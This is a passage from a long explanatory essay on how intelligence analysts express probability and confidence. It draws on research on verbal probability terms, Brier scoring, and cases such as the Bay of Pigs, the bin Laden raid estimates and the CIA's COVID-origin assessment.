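| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The link and the mouse-over failed mainly because people ignored them. Only 47% of the second group opened the table, and those who did opened it for an average of two sentences out of eight. About the same share of the third group used the mouse-over, although the researchers had told them it was there. Even among people who used their aid at least once, the overlap was only 44% for the table and 49% for the mouse-over.

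Putting the range in brackets beside the word worked much better. Participants in that group could score 100% by copying the range, yet they averaged 66%. Some evidently kept their own idea of what "unlikely" means even with the official meaning printed beside it. The experiment measured how people translate the words, not what they would decide after reading them, and its participants were not officials. Still, busy ministers are probably no more willing than survey volunteers to look up a word in a table.

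Readers' answers varied far more for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" than for "likely" and "very likely". This may be partly because a negative word draws attention to the event not happening without indicating how it might fail to happen. The official American and British ranges also differ more for "unlikely", overlapping by only 40% on Wintle's measure, compared with 80% for "likely".

### Context, severity and preference

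Readers interpret a probability word partly by the event it describes. Wintle and colleagues cite research showing that people read the same word differently depending on how severe or memorable the outcome is, for example when the risk is of death instead of infection. Even weather forecasters, who are trained to pair particular phrases with particular numbers, vary as much as anyone else when the context changes. Ho and colleagues expect patients to interpret "unlikely" differently when it describes a side effect of an ordinary painkiller than when it describes one of an experimental treatment for a fatal disease.

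An intelligence brief may use "unlikely" for a cabinet reshuffle on one page and for a missile launch on the next. The analyst may mean 30% both times, but the reader may infer a different probability for each. Readers may let the seriousness of an event affect the probability they infer, and then count that seriousness again when they decide what to do.

Wording can change a reader's choice even when the probability stays the same. In one experiment that Wintle and colleagues describe, almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when it had "some possibility" of working as when its effect was "quite uncertain". A separate group had given the two phrases the same probability. An analyst therefore encourages sanctions a little by writing that there is "some possibility" they will work, and discourages them by writing that this is "quite uncertain", perhaps without intending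 to do either.

Budescu and other colleagues found that people's politics and their views on the environment also affected how they read the climate panel's phrases. Wintle and colleagues found no link between political leaning and people's best estimates for sentences about foreign affairs, but they asked only how liberal or conservative people were, not what they thought of the policies in question. A president who has already chosen a policy has a stronger reason than a survey volunteer to take "likely" to mean "certain".

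In the survey, Wark put expressions into sentences from real intelligence papers, with the names changed, and the most common answers stayed within ten points of those for the words alone. Context may therefore barely change the typical reading of a word but still change individual readings a lot, so the result offers little reassurance to an analyst who writes for one principal.

### "A fair chance" at the Bay of Pigs

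In early 1961 the CIA was preparing to land about a thousand Cuban exiles in Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, reviewed the plan for Defense Secretary Robert McNamara. They concluded that "timely execution of this plan has a fair chance of ultimate success" (memorandum in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1961–1963, Volume X, Cuba*). President Kennedy discussed the evaluation, and the invasion went ahead in April. Castro's forces defeated it within three days.

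In the usual version of this story, the officers used "fair" as a polite way of saying that the plan was more likely to fail than succeed, and Kennedy heard encouragement. The Chiefs' conclusions contain no odds, so this reading depends on what people later said the officers meant. It is plausible, because "fair" can mean either "reasonably good" or "no better than middling".

Even so, the phrase "fair chance" explains only a small part of the decision. The Chiefs called the plans for supply "marginal at best" and said that, without a sizable popular uprising or substantial reinforcements, the Cuban army could eventually destroy the beachhead. They admitted that they knew the quality of the exile force only from second- and third-hand reports, and proposed sending officers to check. Anyone who read the whole list had good reason to worry, whatever "fair" meant. But "fair chance" appeared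 in the last conclusion, after the words "Despite the shortcomings", where a reader who skipped to the end would find it. The judgment could have read as it does in the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, which makes the fair chance conditional on significant local support within the first two days.

That condition was the weakest part of the plan. The National Security Archive (2026) quotes a later investigation by the CIA's inspector general, which found that the agency had no evidence that large numbers of Cubans would or could join the invaders. The planners had assumed that the shock of the landing would set off an uprising. The Chiefs were not much more skeptical and wrote that the invaders could "probably" expect considerable local support. Even if Kennedy had asked what "fair" meant and received an exact percentage, that percentage would have depended on the same assumption.

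Kennedy also heard stronger assurances from others. Richard Bissell, the CIA official in charge of the plan, argued that the exiles had "a good chance of overthrowing" Castro or at least of starting a damaging civil war, in a passage reproduced by the A-Mark Foundation, a nonprofit research group. In Wark's survey a few years later, most analysts and policy officers put "good chance" at about 70%. Bissell was promoting his own plan, which he presented as the last opportunity to remove Castro without open American intervention.

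The Chiefs' "fair chance" also referred to a landing near the town of Trinidad, but the exiles went ashore at the Bay of Pigs, where the operation failed. The Chiefs considered the Trinidad beachhead the best in Cuba for the purpose, and it had hills nearby where the invaders could join the guerrillas if they had to retreat.

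## Numbers in place of words

General David Gray, who wrote the Joint Chiefs' report on the Cuban plan, later said that the officers had used "a fair chance" to mean "not too good". *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) reports that the Chiefs had agreed among themselves on odds of about 30%. In 1977 Gray was still troubled that he had not insisted on giving the president figures.

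A percentage should mean the same thing to the analyst and the reader, and it can show a change too small to turn "likely" into "very likely". It also lets someone check the analysts' estimates afterward, because events they rate at 70% should happen about seven times in ten.

### Words, numbers or both

Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested whether numbers convey probabilities to readers better than words do. Their 1,202 participants were members of the public in the United States and Canada. Participants first saw NATO's five-grade scale, in which "likely" means 60–90% and "unlikely" means 10–40%, but some saw a version without the percentages. They then read a scenario in which 1,000 displaced civilians were in danger, and a one-sentence forecast from an analyst.

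Some participants read that it was "likely" that half of the civilians would survive. Others read "likely" followed by its range, or just the range, a "60% - 90% chance". The researchers also used versions with "unlikely" and versions about half of the civilians dying. Everyone then gave a best estimate of the probability the analyst had in mind. The table covers participants who had seen the full scale.

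| Format | Best estimates inside NATO's range | Answers of about 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Word only | 40% | 37% |
| Word and range | 69% | 9% |
| Range only | 69% | 6% |

Among people who saw only a word, the median answers for "likely" and "unlikely" were almost the same, at or close to 50%. The forecast's wording may have contributed, since "half" was the only quantity in it. But people who reread the scale just before answering still did worse with words than others did with numbers.

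The test favors numbers, because participants had to answer with a number and some had just read one. Three in ten of those who had read one still gave an answer outside the range. Adding the word to the range made no measurable difference, so Mandel and Irwin recommend using numbers alone. They also note that a reader may take "likely (60–90%)" to mean the analyst is unsure where in that range the probability lies, when the range only defines the word. An analyst can avoid this confusion by writing "about 75%".

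### The Defense Intelligence Agency's trial of 1976

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the Pentagon and the armed forces, tried giving its readers percentages half a century ago. Marchio (2014), in *If the Weatherman Can*, reconstructs the trial from declassified files and interviews. The pressure came mainly from Robert Ellsworth, the deputy secretary of defense, who disliked phrases such as "it is believed". Generals Daniel Graham and Samuel Wilson, who ran the agency in those years, were also frustrated with the usual terms, and Wilson wondered why analysts could not give percentages as weather forecasters did.

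In January 1976 the agency began printing percentages in some of its short notices, appraisals and estimates. Each percentage gave the probability that a judgment was right. A letter from A to C showed the analyst's confidence in the sources. The agency then surveyed 750 readers of the notices, and 128 replied. Most liked the percentages, which they said increased their confidence in the agency's judgments. They had little enthusiasm for the letters. They found statements of uncertainty most useful in current intelligence and least useful in basic reference material.

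In July the agency dropped the letters and extended the percentages to every major judgment in the notices. It continued this practice until at least August 1977, and probably in some form for two more years. In 1978 a government review reported that one group of Pentagon customers had particularly praised the percentages.

The analysts were less happy, and several warned that a percentage could suggest more precision than the data or an analyst's "hunch" could support. Don Mathis, who wrote some of the notices, recalled that the percentages "did not always work well", and blamed a lack of training and a failure to track how often judgments proved right. The agency did set up courses, which analysts from elsewhere could attend, but a CIA analyst who took one found that their own office had no interest in using the training.

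Marchio thinks the departure of its sponsors was one of the most important reasons the practice ended, though no document explains why it did. Ellsworth left in January 1977 and Wilson seven months later. Wilson's successor, Eugene Tighe, had doubted that analysts could quantify uncertainty or that doing so would be useful. Many readers also cared little about the practice. None of the 97 producers and readers of intelligence interviewed across the government for an April 1977 study mentioned the percentages as an example to follow. The agencies were also busy with congressional investigations, budget cuts and foreign crises.

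The trial is therefore weak evidence that numbers fail. It is also weak evidence that they work, because only 17% of the readers replied to the survey, and they were judging whether they liked the percentages, not their accuracy. The agency later reversed its position, telling analysts in a 2015 memorandum that it "does not condone" percentages for expressing likelihood (quoted in Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017, *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*).

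### Scoring a probability

Mathis's complaint about keeping track is fairly easy to address with the Brier score, the usual measure of accuracy for probability forecasts. The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 60% scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the event happens and (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

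The score can also show what a vague word costs. Suppose the true chance of an event is *p*, the analyst believes this, and the reader comes away with *r*. The reader's expected score is

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)².

The term *p*(1 − *p*) comes from the uncertainty of the event, and no wording can reduce it. The misunderstanding adds the term (*r* − *p*)², which is zero only when *r* equals *p*.

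An analyst who believes the chance is 58% might write "likely", which covers 55–80% on the American scale. A reader who takes the middle of that range assumes 67.5%. The difference adds (0.675 − 0.58)², or about 0.009, to the expected score, raising it from 0.244 to 0.253. This reader would have done slightly better by ignoring the analyst and assuming 50%.

Whether a loss of 0.009 matters depends on the decision. Suppose an armed escort for an aid convoy costs $6 million, and an ambush without one would do $10 million of damage. The escort is worth paying for if the chance of an ambush is above 60%. At 58%, the expected damage is $5.8 million, so the convoy should go without an escort. A reader who thinks the chance is 67.5% expects $6.75 million of damage and pays for the escort, wasting $200,000 on average. If the escort had cost $4 million or $8 million, the reader would have made the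 right choice despite the misunderstanding.

The misreading costs about $45,000 on average across escort prices from zero to $10 million, which is half of 0.009 times the damage. That is small for one convoy, but it adds up over hundreds of decisions and grows with the damage.

The Brier score also gives equal gaps between probabilities the same penalty, which can hide important errors about rare events. A reader who takes a 1% risk to be 10.5% loses the same 0.009, although they overestimate the danger about tenfold.

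### How good analysts' numbers are

A clear percentage can still be wrong. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts that a Canadian intelligence unit had made between 2005 and 2011. The forecasts included numerical probabilities, such as "very unlikely [1/10]", and subject experts determined what had happened. About 94% of the forecasts gave a probability above 50% to an event that happened or below 50% to one that didn't.

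The average Brier score was 0.074. Someone who gave the overall frequency of such events as every forecast would have scored 0.240. The analysts improved on this by 0.182 through discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to the events that happened than to those that did not. They lost 0.016 through imperfect calibration, which means their stated probabilities did not exactly match how often the events happened. Their forecasts therefore accounted for 76% of the variation in outcomes (0.182 out of 0.240).

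The calibration error was mostly underconfidence. On average the forecasts were about eight percentage points too close to 50%, and the gap was wider for difficult and important questions. Mandel and Barnes found that they could correct much of this afterward by making the forecasts more extreme, for example by changing 60% to 75% and 75% to 90%. This reduced the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 points to 4.6. But they tested the correction on the same forecasts they had used to choose it, and it changed 90% to 100%, a certainty that analysts should not claim lightly.

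The study covered one unit in one country, and the researchers had to leave out some forecasts. About 20% of the forecasts with numbers were worded too loosely to score, and another group used words such as "could" instead of a number. When the researchers treated either group as almost uninformative, the average score was still below 0.10. In a larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), Mandel and Barnes examined 3,622 forecasts and could score 2,013 of them. They again found good calibration, good discrimination and underconfidence, and no sign that easy topics explained the results.

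The newest large study, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), found much lower accuracy. It collected more than 60,000 judgments from 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from over forty countries who were attending defense colleges. Participants estimated the chance that statements were true, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. Statements they rated at 90% were true only 57% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and most would have done better by answering 50% to everything.

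Using the official terms instead of percentages did not prevent overconfidence. When a random subset of participants used these terms, 32% of the statements they called "almost certain" were false.

Friedman also gave a random group a two-minute text explaining that earlier participants had been overconfident. Those who read it scored 0.274 on average, compared with 0.291 for those who did not (lower is better). The improvement was real but modest, and the readers would still have done better by answering 50% to every question. A single survey cannot show whether the effect lasts.

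These results and the Canadian ones can both be right. The officials were answering dozens of questions quickly, outside any formal work process, and most were not intelligence analysts. The Canadians were writing official reports on subjects they covered professionally. Friedman suggests that organizations may restrain their members' natural overconfidence, and even overcorrect for it. An agency therefore has to measure its own analysts before it tells them to be bolder or more cautious.

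It is difficult to score a report's accuracy when the report contains only words. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* describes how people read such reports and estimated the probabilities behind them. Their estimates closely followed their own forecasts, so the resulting score may have measured the readers' skill as well as the reports' accuracy.

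### What rounding loses

If analysts could not tell a 60% chance from a 70% chance, they would lose nothing by using one word for both. Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested this with 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The top 2% of participants each year were called superforecasters. The researchers rounded every forecast to the middle of a band, as if the forecaster had used a word and the reader had taken its midpoint, and measured how much worse the Brier scores became.

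| Bands | Average loss, all forecasters | Average loss, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The official American seven | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% | 40% |
| Three equal bands | 12% | 236% |
| Two equal bands | 31% | 562% |

The phrase "we judge" is roughly equivalent to using two bands, since it suggests only that something is more likely than not. The superforecasters' percentage losses look enormous partly because their scores were already close to zero, so a small loss is a large share of the score. Their median loss with the official bands was only 1.7%.

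Rounding consistently throws away information, as the researchers conclude, but with the official scale the average loss is tiny, largely because the bands at the ends are narrow. Ho and colleagues found that those same bands matched analysts' ordinary usage poorly. The calculation also assumes that every reader knows the scale. In Mandel and Irwin's experiment, most readers who were given words did not understand them in the official sense, even after seeing the official meaning. Misreading is therefore a stronger argument for numbers than the width of the bands, except when an analyst is unusually good or the event is very rare.

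### False precision

The oldest objection, which Kent's opponents raised, is that a number looks more scientific than the judgment behind it. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asks what the difference is between a 6-in-10 chance and a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". The tournament results suggest that such differences are often informative. An analyst who cannot distinguish that finely can write "60 to 70%", which is still clearer than "likely".

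The more worrying claim is that numbers make leaders reckless. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this on 407 students, mostly officers, at two American military colleges, and on members of the public. Participants read about a proposed operation, such as a raid to free hostages in Syria, with the probabilities given either in words or in percentages. They then rated their support for acting and for waiting for more information, each on a seven-point scale. If numbers create an illusion of rigor, those who saw percentages should have been keener to act and less willing to wait.

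Percentages did not make officials more reckless. Among the public, percentages reduced support for acting by 0.45 points. Among the larger group of officials, 208 students at the National War College, support fell by an average of only 0.10 points, well within chance. At the other college, support for acting fell from 5.33 to 4.52, and support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. But students there saw only the hostage scenario, which also produced the only significant result at the National War College. The evidence that numbers make officials more careful therefore comes from one scenario.

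It is also unclear why the numbers had this effect. The researchers turned "likely" into 65% and "very likely" into 80%, which may be lower than readers of the words had in mind. Readers can also multiply percentages. In one version of the hostage story, the hostages were "likely" to be in the compound, and if they were, the raid was "very likely" to bring them out alive. Multiplying 65% by 80% gives a 52% chance of bringing them out alive, which is less promising than the words sound.

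The same researchers also found that percentages can cause problems for the people writing the estimates. War college students who used percentages gave more extreme estimates than those who used words, and their Brier scores were 14% worse. The gap shrank to 6% when the researchers used another method to convert the words to numbers. It came mostly from the weakest participants and was not significant among those who scored better than the median. An agency that adopts percentages should therefore expect to train some of its analysts, as the DIA tried to do.

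### Anchoring, blame and readers who dislike numbers

Anchoring is the tendency to stick too close to the first figure one hears. A president told "70%" on Monday may move only to 65% on Thursday, when new evidence calls for 40%. But the word "likely" can anchor readers too, and they can't tell how far a later "likely" has moved from the first. Giving a low and a high estimate along with the best one helps, and Mandel and Irwin note that it also reduces the differences between readers' interpretations.

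Before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, President Barack Obama's advisers had different estimates of the chance that bin Laden was in the compound. The CIA's deputy director put it at 60% and other analysts at 40%, according to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014). Obama later called it "a 55-45 situation", though other accounts say he treated it as a coin flip. He ordered the raid knowing that bin Laden might not be there.

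Analysts have their own reason to avoid numbers. If they give an event a 20% chance and it happens, critics will say they got it wrong. "Unlikely" leaves them more room to explain afterward what they meant. Analysts need a record of many forecasts to defend a single one. Out of 50 events rated at 20%, about ten should happen, and if none do, the analysts have been exaggerating the danger. Friedman, in *War and Chance* (2019), argues that explicit probabilities are politically defensible. This is more convincing for an agency that can produce such a record as soon as a failure occurs, but Friedman notes that the US agencies have resisted collecting one for fear of exposing analysts to criticism.

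Fear of blame could also distort the numbers. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* warns that constant pressure to avoid overconfidence can make analysts underconfident, so leaders learn less from their reports than they could. The Canadian forecasts fit this pattern, since they were most underconfident on the most important questions. The war college students were overconfident when they used percentages, but their careers didn't depend on their answers.

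Some leaders dislike numbers, though perhaps fewer than analysts suppose. Several studies that Mandel and Irwin cite found that people prefer to give probabilities in words but to receive them as numbers. Using words instead doesn't solve the problem for readers who are bad at arithmetic, because they also had more trouble matching NATO's scale. Adding a word to a number did no measurable harm in that experiment, so an analyst can write "likely, about 60%" and let the reader use either. If a principal insists on words alone, the analyst can still record the percentage in the file, where colleagues can score it later and the briefer can find it when someone asks what "likely" meant.

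## Confidence levels

An analyst who writes "likely, about 60%" gives the odds of an event but not the basis for them, which might be years of reporting by several sources or one intercepted phone call. US analysts describe that basis with a confidence level. They might write, "The rebels will probably close the airport. We have moderate confidence in this judgment." Here "probably" describes how likely the closure is, and "moderate confidence" describes the evidence and reasoning behind that estimate.

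A probability and an analyst's confidence in it can vary separately. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) gives the example of a political analyst who puts a candidate's chance of winning at 50%. The analyst may have finished a rigorous study that shows an even race, or may know nothing about the race.

### The official criteria

Under Directive 203, ODNI lets confidence rest on the logic and evidence behind a judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on the analysts' understanding of the topic. The directive does not define the levels. The National Intelligence Council does so in a box that it prints in its estimates. In the 2007 estimate on Iran, the box gave roughly these meanings:

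| Level | General meaning |
|---|---|
| High | The information is of high quality, or the question is one that allows a solid judgment |
| Moderate | The information is plausible and credibly sourced, but not good enough or well enough corroborated for a higher rating |
| Low | The information is questionable, fragmentary or poorly corroborated, or the analysts have serious concerns about the sources |

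The council added that even a high-confidence judgment is not a fact and can be wrong.

Later guidelines from the council and the Defense Intelligence Agency add other factors, such as gaps in knowledge and the potential for deception. Friedman and Zeckhauser doubt that anyone can put all of these on one scale. They also think the number of sources is a poor guide, because one decisive source can justify a firm judgment, just as one credible eyewitness can justify a conviction.

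### Two estimates of 60%

Suppose aid convoys drive regularly to a besieged town, and two analysts each put the chance that the next one gets through at 60%. One is a newcomer who knows of only ten past convoys, six of which got through. The other is a veteran who knows of a hundred, 60 of which got through.

Statisticians describe such beliefs with a Beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*), where *a* and *b* work like counts of past successes and failures. The estimated chance of another success is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Each new success adds one to *a*, and each new failure adds one to *b*.

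| | Newcomer, Beta(6, 4) | Veteran, Beta(60, 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the next convoy gets through | 6/10 = 60% | 60/100 = 60% |
| Range with a 90% chance of containing the true rate | 35–83% | 52–68% |
| Estimate after three convoys in a row fail | 6/13 = 46% | 60/103 = 58% |
| Failures in a row that would bring the estimate below 50% | 3 | 21 |

A minister who will send a convoy if its chance of success is at least 50% should send tomorrow's on either analyst's advice. The difference between the analysts matters if the minister can wait. Suppose a large convoy could wait until three small ones had tried the road. The chance that all three fail, the only result that would change the minister's mind, is 4/10 × 5/11 × 6/12, or about 9%, by the newcomer's figures. No result from three convoys could change it by the veteran's figures, so waiting would only delay the food.

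Most intelligence questions are not part of a series of similar events, so analysts can rarely calculate their confidence this way. The newcomer's estimate can also change easily only because more convoys are coming. If no more evidence can arrive, even an estimate based on very little evidence will stay the same. The official criteria describe the evidence analysts already have, but a principal deciding whether to wait also needs to know whether more could arrive.

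### The official guidance since 2002

ODNI (2024) released a paper from about 2019 on the history of confidence levels, produced by the National Intelligence University, the agencies' own college. In the 1950s and 1960s, analysts used "confidence" mainly for the margin of error around a number, such as Soviet economic output. Kent's essay on probability words did not discuss confidence. In 1984 a committee dealing with an estimate on Soviet chemical weapons produced a "Confidence Level Table" which, despite its name, matched likelihood phrases with percentages.

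By the early 2000s analysts were attaching confidence levels to their judgments more often, but still without defining them. In the October 2002 estimate they stated with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its weapons programs and expanding some of them. As Friedman and Zeckhauser point out, this could have meant that the judgment was 90% likely to be true, or that most analysts agreed it was 60% likely. Michael Morell, later the CIA's deputy director, thought the analysts' biggest mistake was never rigorously asking themselves how confident they were, which he considered worse than reaching the wrong conclusion.

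The first version of Directive 203, in 2007, required analysts to state their confidence and explain the basis for it. But it did not define "confidence", so the agencies wrote their own criteria. Most settled on three levels and gave the most weight to the quality of the sources. Some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. As a result, "moderate" confidence could mean different things at different agencies.

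Senior readers complained that they could not follow the confidence statements. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, ordered that council papers and PDB items give likelihood and confidence in separate statements. The 2015 version of Directive 203 bans putting the two in the same sentence.

The confusion continued after the new rule. The council hired a contractor to study what the levels meant, and agencies were still issuing new guidance in 2018. In 2021, ODNI's *Unclassified Summary of Assessment on COVID-19 Origins* reported that most agencies "assess with low confidence" that the virus "probably was not genetically engineered". That sentence breaks the 2015 rule, and a reader could easily think the analysts had hedged the same claim twice.

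The university's paper also mentions that analysts appear to default to "moderate" in most assessments, though it gives no count. The habit would be easy to understand, since an analyst who chooses "high" is exposed to blame, and one who chooses "low" may be asked why the agency issued the judgment at all. If most judgments carry the same rating, a principal cannot use it to tell the strong ones from the weak ones.

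The paper offers four options:

- Reinforce the levels with one clear definition for every agency, after a trial that could end in dropping it.
- Refine the concept, which analysts borrowed from statistics without the formulas that made it rigorous there.
- Replace the levels with another way of expressing uncertainty.
- Do nothing.

The paper does not choose among these and asks colleagues for their views. But it suggests that clearer guidance would not be enough, because the problem probably lies in the concept itself.

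### Near certainty with low confidence

As an example of a nonsensical judgment, the university's paper describes analysts saying with low confidence that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow. In 2007 Michael Hayden, then the CIA director, gave President George W. Bush a similar judgment about a nuclear reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar. In Hayden's account, which Friedman and Zeckhauser quote, he was sure that the reactor was part of a weapons program ("Of course it is"). But the CIA could find no plant for extracting the plutonium and no work on a weapon, so he offered the judgment with low confidence.

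Hayden's position made sense because general knowledge can support a judgment when evidence about the particular case is missing. A doctor can tell a patient without running a test that a disease is very unlikely, because it is rare. Hayden lacked direct evidence of a weapons program, but he could find no other good explanation for the reactor. But it is hard to be almost certain that an army will invade tomorrow without good evidence about that army.

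Bush replied that his policy of preemption required an imminent threat, which he could hardly claim on a low-confidence judgment, and he decided not to strike. He also had time to wait, because the reactor was years away from producing material for a bomb. Israel destroyed the reactor later that year.

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a confidence level mixes up three things: how reliable the evidence is, how far reasonable analysts could disagree, and how much the estimate might change with more information. Climate scientists, for example, have detailed simulations but still get different results from different models. Estimates of the chance of a war between the United States and China by 2030 are largely speculative, yet more study would probably not change them much.

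To see whether officials care about these distinctions, they surveyed 223 military officers and civilian officials at the National War College. Each read three scenarios, including a raid to free hostages who had a 60% or 75% chance of being in a certain compound. The researchers randomly varied whether the analysts had much reliable evidence, whether they disagreed, and whether further investigation could change their estimate. The table shows, on a seven-point scale, how strongly officials favored gathering more information before deciding.

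| | Estimate could change | Estimate unlikely to change |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagree significantly | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Analysts disagree little | 5.19 | 4.31 |

Officials were clearly more willing to decide without more information only when the analysts agreed and did not expect to change their minds. Support for the operation depended on the probability, how much the analysts disagreed and how likely they were to change their minds. The reliability of the evidence had a weaker effect, just short of statistical significance. The officials read this information in plain sentences, for example, that the analysts had "little" reliable evidence, so the results do not show that they would have understood a rating of "moderate".

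In a second survey, 1,000 people recruited online made political forecasts and rated each one separately on evidence, room for disagreement and likelihood of change. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time, and a single confidence level would have hidden the differences. When asked about Hillary Clinton's chances in the 2016 election, for example, they tended to say that they had plenty of reliable information and would not change their minds, but that reasonable people could disagree.

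### The bin Laden estimates

In the spring of 2011, US officials debated whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Intelligence officers had followed his suspected former courier there, but the compound might have belonged to another terrorist, a drug dealer or a wealthy recluse. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, use published accounts to list the estimates President Barack Obama heard at a meeting in March.

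| Source of the estimate | Chance that bin Laden was there |
|---|---|
| Head of the CIA's bin Laden team | 95% |
| Most of the others | About 80% |
| Michael Morell, CIA deputy director | 60% |
| A "red team" with orders to question the evidence | 30% or 40% |

Obama reportedly complained that the discussion had produced "not more certainty but more confusion". Friedman and Zeckhauser write that he settled on odds of about 50/50, but Kay disputes this reading of his remarks in *The Point Of Probabilities*.

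To explain how he could have combined the estimates, they start with two that seem equally believable, 40% and 80%. This is like drawing a marble from one of two identical-looking urns, one with 40 red marbles in every 100 and the other with 80. The chance of drawing a red marble is ½ × 40% + ½ × 80% = 60%. Anyone who acts as if it were 50% gives the lower estimate more weight, despite having called the two equally believable.

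By the same method, estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% average 69%. More believable estimates should count for more. The red team had orders to be skeptical, so its estimate deserves less weight, and the head of the bin Laden team may have been too attached to the team's own work. Halving the weight of both still gives 69%, while leaving out only the red team gives 78%. If Obama did use 50%, he was more pessimistic than his advisers' estimates justified. He could reasonably have required a high probability before risking soldiers' lives, but that requirement didn't justify lowering his estimate of the probability.

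Averaging works only if everyone has seen the same evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both begin with a 5% chance that a country will attack its neighbor. One learns of secret arms imports and raises the estimate to 30%, and the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and raises it to 40%. The average is 35%, but someone who knew both facts should be more worried than either analyst. If the two facts are independent evidence, Bayes' rule gives a chance of about 84%. In the Abbottabad case, Morell said that everyone was looking at the same intelligence and that the estimates differed because of people's past experience.

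Friedman and Zeckhauser wanted the president to receive one combined figure. Their 2017 article recounts that when Obama asked why the estimates differed, Morell explained that the counterterrorism officers trusted their judgment after recent successes, while the Iraq estimate had made him wary of circumstantial evidence. Morell recalls that this conversation played an important part in how Obama saw the decision. If Obama had heard only "69%", he would have had no reason to ask. The combined figure should therefore come with a sentence on why the estimates differ.

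Obama also had to decide whether to wait. To help with that decision, Friedman and Zeckhauser would replace the usual confidence level with a forecast of how the estimate might change, which they call its responsiveness. They describe three situations in which the chance that bin Laden is there is 70% today. The last column of the table assumes a president who would order the raid if the chance were 50% or higher.

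| What analysts expect within a month | Possible new estimates | Chance that waiting would stop the raid |
|---|---|---|
| No new information | 60%, 70% or 80%, all equally likely | 0% |
| Minor new information | 80% (75% chance), 50% (20% chance) or 0% (5% chance) | 5% |
| Possibly decisive information | 100% (35% chance), 70% (50% chance) or 0% (15% chance) | 15% |

In each row, the possible new estimates average 70% when weighted by their chances. They have to, because analysts who expect their estimate to rise should raise it now. Colleagues can use this as a simple check on whether a forecast is consistent.

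When officials first told Obama about the compound in the fall of 2010, he asked for more intelligence. By the spring they had run out of practical ways to get it and still could not identify the occupants. Each week of waiting also gave bin Laden another chance to notice the surveillance or move. Analysts could have reported the same low or moderate confidence in the fall and the spring, but by the spring waiting was unlikely to produce much more intelligence.

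### The CIA and the origin of COVID-19

For years the CIA said it could not tell whether the COVID-19 pandemic began with an infected animal or an accident in a Chinese laboratory. On January 25, 2025, it said it "assesses with low confidence" that a research-related origin is more likely than a natural one, according to CBS News' *CIA now says COVID most likely originated from a lab leak*. The agency added that both remained plausible.

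The CIA had no new intelligence and had reanalyzed what it already held. KSL's *CIA now says COVID-19 'more likely' to have come from lab* reports that William Burns, the outgoing director, had asked the analysts for a clear conclusion about the virus's origin. John Ratcliffe, the new director, ordered the assessment's release two days after taking office. He had already called the lab leak the only theory that science, intelligence and common sense supported.

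"More likely" could mean any probability above 50%. Fortune (2025) explained "low confidence" as meaning the evidence was deficient, inconclusive or contradictory. A leader would want to know which, because missing evidence calls for more collection, while contradictory evidence may call for a closer look at the sources.

CBS News and Fortune kept the CIA's "low confidence" in their headlines about COVID's origin. KSL and FOX 5 DC's *CIA says lab leak favored as likely COVID origin* (2025) mentioned the confidence level only in the text. Senator Tom Cotton, chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the finding that a lab leak was "the most plausible explanation" and said the next step was to make China pay.

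The CIA's sentence combined likelihood and confidence, contrary to Directive 203. But putting them in separate sentences can make the confidence level easier to miss. KSL opened by reporting only that a lab origin was "more likely", so someone who stopped there would have missed the confidence level. A plainer sentence, such as "The CIA leans toward a laboratory origin, on weak evidence", would have made likelihood and confidence harder to separate and needed no definitions.

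The advocacy group U.S. Right to Know used a lawsuit to obtain a National Intelligence Council memo dated eight days before the CIA's announcement. ODNI (2026) released it in June 2026 with much of the text blacked out. The group's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study* reports that the CIA had joined the FBI and the Department of Energy in favoring a laboratory origin, while four other agencies and the council still favored a natural one. Two agencies had changed their confidence in some judgments because of new reporting, but the public version omits which agencies and what they had learned.

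ODNI published a press release titled *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID* two days after the date on its letter releasing the memo. ODNI's *Press Releases 2026* (2026) summarizes the release and calls the research "widely viewed as the source of the unintentional lab leak that sparked the pandemic". The summary gives no confidence level and treats the leak itself as a fact.

The CIA's low rating also does not show whether better evidence is likely to arrive. Intelligence officials have said that the question may never be settled because China will not cooperate. Yet the council's memo mentions a plan for an independent panel of outside experts, and two agencies had recently changed their confidence levels because of new reporting. A principal considering sanctions against China would need to know whether the analysts thought waiting another year was likely to help.

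## Recording disagreement

A US agency that disagrees with a joint assessment can put its disagreement in writing, which is why the council's memo on the origin of COVID-19 could report a split. Leaders who see only the majority view may think the evidence leaves little room for doubt, but if they see every objection, they may not know which ones to take seriously.

### Bargaining over the text

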